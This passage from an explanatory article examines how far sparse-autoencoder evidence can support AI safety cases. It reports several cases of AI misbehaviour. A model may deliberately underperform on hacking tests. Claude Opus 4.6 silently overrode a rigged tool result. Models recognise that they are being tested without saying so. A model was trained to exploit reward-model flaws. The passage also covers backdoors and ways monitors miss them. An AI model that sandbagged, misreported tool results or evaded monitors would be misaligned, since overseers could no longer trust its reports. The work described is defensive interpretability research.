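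In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety-related classification task. Chanin cites these results as further evidence that benchmarks overstate the quality of SAEs. The DeepMind team announced in the same report that it was making SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

These results are strong evidence against using an SAE when a researcher already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it. A probe can use everything in the activation, whereas an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. But as Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE can do worse than a probe and still have found real features, since task performance doesn't establish whether a particular latent matches a feature.

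### Discovering unknown concepts

Some researchers reply that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts than for detecting or changing ones that people have already named. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE needs no labels, so a researcher can look for concepts by examining what its latents respond to.

In a small example from Makelov and colleagues, SAEs trained on general text were poor at controlling the model's answers about names, but many of their latents had clear meanings in the task. Counting the latents of each kind accurately showed what each attention head was already known to do and suggested several details that earlier work on the mechanism had not reported. The evidence that these latents behave similarly on ordinary text was anecdotal.

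The benchmarks provide little evidence for or against this use. Most SAEBench measures start with a list of known concepts, which covers only a small part of what a language model represents. The interpretability score doesn't use one, but it rates a latent that tracks an obvious pattern as highly as one that reveals something new. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss insights that researchers gain by examining latents by hand.

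## Which measurements can a safety case rest on?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An SAE can support some of the argument's claims, but each claim needs its own measurement, and the usual SAE scores rarely provide it.

### From a broad claim to a measurement

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests isn't sufficient. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what tools.

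A common format divides a safety case into claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks down the claim that a model can't help cyberattackers in this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the argument for such a claim an inability argument and contrasts it with the reasoning in traditional safety cases about how a system might fail.

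An SAE would usually support one of the narrower claims. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't help attackers because it failed a set of hacking tests. This argument assumes the model didn't fail on purpose. To support that assumption, the developer could check that no latent related to deception or to being tested fired during the tests. But this check is useful only if those latents would have fired had the model been holding back, and an explained variance of 95% provides no evidence of that.

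Shi and colleagues grade interpretability results on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, but to support a claim near the top, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

### Four claims and their tests

These are four claims that a developer might want an SAE to support, roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

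| Claim | Relevant measurement | Control | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor will detect a concept | Share of real cases it catches, at an acceptable rate of false alarms, on new data | A probe trained on the same examples | Cases in which the latent stays silent |
| A latent causes a behaviour | Change in the behaviour when researchers weaken or strengthen the latent | Changes of the same size along random directions and other latents | The control has the same effect, or the effect appears only at unnatural strengths |
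| An explanation covers the computation behind an output | Share of the influence on the output that runs through latents; accuracy of predictions about interventions | Predictions written down before the interventions | A large share of influence from unexplained error, or failed predictions |
| No dangerous mechanism is present | None is sufficient; the detection rate on models with planted mechanisms is partial evidence | A blind search that includes models with nothing planted | A single mechanism that the search missed |

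The table omits loss recovered and explained variance because a good score on either doesn't establish any of the four claims, although both are useful for noticing a bad SAE. It also omits the automated interpretability score, because SAEs with partly random weights scored almost as well as trained ones.

### Shrinkage and a monitor's threshold

A simple SAE monitor raises an alarm when a chosen latent fires above a fixed threshold. Suppose a team wants an alarm whenever a feature's true strength is above 1.0, so it sets the threshold at 1.0. If the SAE has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, each activation is 0.2 too low:

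| True strength | Activation | Alarm at 1.0? | Alarm at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0 | No | No |

The feature with strength 1.1 should trigger the alarm, but its activation is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 fixes this. If the team later decides that even faint traces of the concept matter, changing the threshold won't help detect the feature in the bottom row, because its latent is zero, just as it is on inputs without the feature.

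Choosing a threshold from the same SAE's activations on labelled examples already corrects for the average shrinkage. Shrinkage is more likely to go uncorrected when the threshold comes from another source, such as a probe or an older SAE with a lighter penalty. Recalibration is also less exact when directions overlap, because how much a latent's activation shrinks then depends on which other latents are active, so two inputs with the same true strength can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

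Switching to a JumpReLU SAE would fix the problem in the middle row but not necessarily the one in the bottom row, because JumpReLU's threshold also sets weak readings to zero. Absorption can stop a latent from firing however strong the feature is, as when the "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short", and a latent that matches a feature's direction may never fire for that feature. A team can find such cases only by testing the monitor on many varied examples of the concept.

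The number of test cases limits how strong the claim can be. If a monitor catches all 300 test cases, the team can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of such cases, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 300 only 5% of the time. This assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, which is doubtful if people are trying to evade the monitor.

False alarms matter too. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves the concept, and the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches nine of the ten real cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a second, more resource-intensive check on the 1,009 flagged conversations may be easy, but blocking them all may be unacceptable.

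### Showing that a latent causes a behaviour

To show that a latent causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the latent and observe whether the behaviour changes. The text on which a latent fires is only suggestive evidence, since the latent may track a pattern that the model never uses.

If a latent normally fires at up to 5 and the behaviour appears only when researchers set it to 50, the experiment shows what a large push in that direction can do, but not that the latent produces the behaviour in ordinary use. A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so the test needs pushes of the same size in random directions as a control.

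A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Switching off one latent may leave a behaviour unchanged because several latents carry the same feature, or because shrinkage left part of the feature in the reconstruction error. That result would show that this latent isn't necessary for the behaviour, but the feature still could be.

Testing every latent would take a long time, so it helps to know which ones to try. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported in *Circuits Updates – May 2026* that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether intervening on the latent will steer behaviour. These predictions can narrow the search, but a safety case would still need the results of the interventions.

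### What circuit graphs leave out

An explanation of an output has to cover the steps from the input tokens, through the latents at each layer, to the final prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such explanations with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

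Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. Errors at one layer also change the inputs to the next, so they can build up.

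To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a *local* replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token. The outputs then match the original exactly, but they would match with any transcoder, even a useless one, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

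The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens and the errors that the researchers added back. Its edges show how much each node directly contributes to later ones. An error node can contribute to later latents and to the output, but it has no incoming edges, because it is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Anything the dictionary missed ends up in these error nodes, and the graph can't trace it back any further.

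The **replacement score** is the share of paths to the output, weighted by strength, that start at the input tokens and pass only through latents. Suppose the output gets 70% of its influence from one latent and 30% from an error node, and that latent gets 80% of its influence from the input tokens and 20% from an earlier error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The other 44% comes from the error nodes, even though they contribute no more than 30% at either step.

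For the 18-layer model, the reported score of a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents is 0.61. That is much better than the 0.37 for single-layer transcoders, but 39% of the weighted influence still passes through error nodes. L1 shrinkage isn't the cause, because these transcoders use a JumpReLU and a tanh penalty.

An explanation with a score of 0.61 may be right about everything important if the other 39% consists of many small, unrelated corrections. With the same score, it may be badly wrong about a refusal if the other 39% includes the step that decides whether the model refuses a request. The score doesn't measure how likely the explanation is to be right.

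Some gaps don't lower the score at all. In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials, but it shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model directs its attention. The graph can't show this because it takes the attention patterns as given.

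An explanation could have no error nodes and still describe the wrong steps. Cross-layer latents can write directly to later layers, so a transcoder can reproduce a two-step computation in a single step. The sparsity penalty favours the single step if it requires fewer active latents. The output would be correct, but the graph would omit the intermediate step, which might be the one a safety investigator cares about.

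Interventions are the best check on all these problems. Researchers change a latent in the original model and compare the effects on later latents and on the output with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent of this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. They found that the effects generally agreed with their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Agreement is good evidence for the tested parts of an explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because researchers can't intervene on a latent that the dictionary doesn't contain.

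### Why averages can't show that a mechanism is absent

Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, and an SAE fails to reproduce it. Splicing in the SAE raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million and changes nothing else. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss when the logarithm is natural.) On that token, the probability of the original behaviour falls by a factor of about 22,000, for example from 0.9 to 0.00004. The average loss rises by

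10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

Loss recovered would be 99.9999% if the original loss were 2.5 and the zero-ablated loss were 12, as in an earlier example. An average KL divergence would be just as uninformative.

With a real SAE, even a very precise average wouldn't help much, because splicing changes the loss on every token. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Over 100 million tokens, the average then has a standard error of 0.00005 nats, five times the effect of the backdoor. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take 2.5 billion tokens, and even then nobody could tell whether a backdoor or a slightly worse dictionary had caused the increase.

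It is much better to look at the worst tokens individually. The same 100 million tokens would contain about 100 of these failures, which would probably stand out in a list sorted by the rise in loss. Such a list is a good way to find what the dictionary missed, but only if the trigger occurs in the test data. A secret phrase may never appear in ordinary text, so its measured rate would be zero after any number of tokens, even though someone who knows the phrase could use it every time. An SAE breaks down only the activations from the inputs it receives, and a dormant backdoor may leave no trace in them.

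A model can also lose common abilities while its average loss changes only slightly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that splicing one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. He argued that an SAE might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do well because the right scaling curve is difficult to find. This objection affects the compute estimate more than the point about missing features.

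Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about the subject, but most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A safety case that used the low test scores to claim the knowledge was gone would have been wrong.

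### SAE evidence in a 2026 audit

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can use SAE evidence without relying on it alone. The auditors had noticed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one test, they asked it an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report tool results accurately.

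The first hypothesis came from a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written description. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built from SAE latents. In the graph, latents for "ends with 91" were already active on the original question and influenced the final answer more strongly than the latents for the tool's "92" did.

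Here the SAE supported a narrow claim about one output, and it agreed with a very different method. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because both methods start from the same model's activations and train on reconstruction. In another case, the researchers found corroboration outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

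### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method in May. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other reads the text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for a low squared error between the original vector and the reproduction. The text takes the place of an SAE's list of active latents.

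This objective doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A made-up description would earn full reward if the second model could recover the activation from it. To make the text readable at the start, the researchers trained both models on summaries written by another language model, then penalized large departures from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

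Faithfulness is therefore as open a question for NLAs as it is for SAEs. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But a substantial share of the specific statements about the input text was false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme and statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable.

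These errors are easy to catch by checking the input, but statements about what the model was "thinking" can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such statements change when they should. Using 50 random tokens from each response, they counted how often the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested. This happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its written output. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from representing its situation as a test.

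The hacking example needs this kind of evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers caution that the rates are good only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, and on one evaluation the NLA missed awareness that the model had stated openly.

SAEs still have two advantages over NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE might need little enough compute to run on all of a model's output. An NLA also contains a full language model, which could add plausible inferences that aren't in the activation, and an SAE's simple encoder is less able to do this.

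### The return to neurons

Other researchers question whether a learned dictionary is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. From preliminary audits of one language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He describes this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

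His colleagues at the company Goodfire followed with measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

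Neurons have a clear advantage for a safety case. The model itself computes a neuron's activation, so no sparsity penalty shrinks it and there is no reconstruction error. But the test of discarding weak activations again relies on an average, the 2.9% rise in loss. If the loss were 2.5 nats, that rise would be about 0.07 nats, roughly 7,000 times the effect of the backdoor in the earlier example. The discarded activations could therefore be essential on rare inputs.

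It is also unclear whether explanations based on neurons remain manageable in large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of a single token might have to cover a large part of those neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, their number makes a complete account of an output harder.

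In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only its inputs, but it contributes the same name in both contexts.

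In the second part of their work, steering the model with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with SAEs, a trained classifier is therefore usually a better monitor than neurons for a concept that a developer can already name and label.

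### What developers now prioritise

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misaligned behaviour they don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

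One reason to examine a model's internal representations is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted. Both call for evidence about particular concepts and outputs, which is easier to get than a complete decomposition.

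Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Work on SAEs continued after both changes. In *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described a version published by Anthropic's fellows programme that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. But researchers now have more alternatives to SAEs. In *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced the J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens that reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is a single linear map at each layer and needs no dictionary of latents.

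### Hypotheses and proof of absence

Because SAEs need no labelled examples, they are well suited to generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. A misleading latent wastes some of a researcher's time, but a follow-up experiment or a search of the training data should expose the mistake. If a dictionary lacks a latent for something dangerous, researchers have no hypothesis to test and may not notice the omission.

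Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, ran an auditing experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study, and among other things, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

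Access to an SAE didn't reliably help the agent. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An auditor who took the missing latent as proof would have concluded that the model had no such concept. Yet agents with an NLA could find the cause, even without access to the training data, from descriptions of the habits as known reward-model biases.

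The comparison somewhat favors the NLA. Both tools were trained on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those documents. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents. This dependence on training data makes a proof of absence harder, because an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in a model can't make sure that the SAE's training data covers it.

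A developer could reply that a safety case needs only a low probability of danger, not a proof. This is a reasonable reply, and planted mechanisms make it possible to attach numbers to it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. A search with SAEs finds 80% of the mechanisms that another team has planted in test models and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing in the real model, the probability falls to

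(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

That reduction is useful, but it depends on the search finding mechanisms that arise by accident in training as reliably as it finds planted ones. If it would find only 10% of the accidental ones, the probability falls only from 5% to about 4.5%. Developers can measure the detection rate for planted mechanisms as precisely as they like by planting more. The rate for accidental mechanisms is much harder to estimate, because developers can count only those that somebody eventually found.
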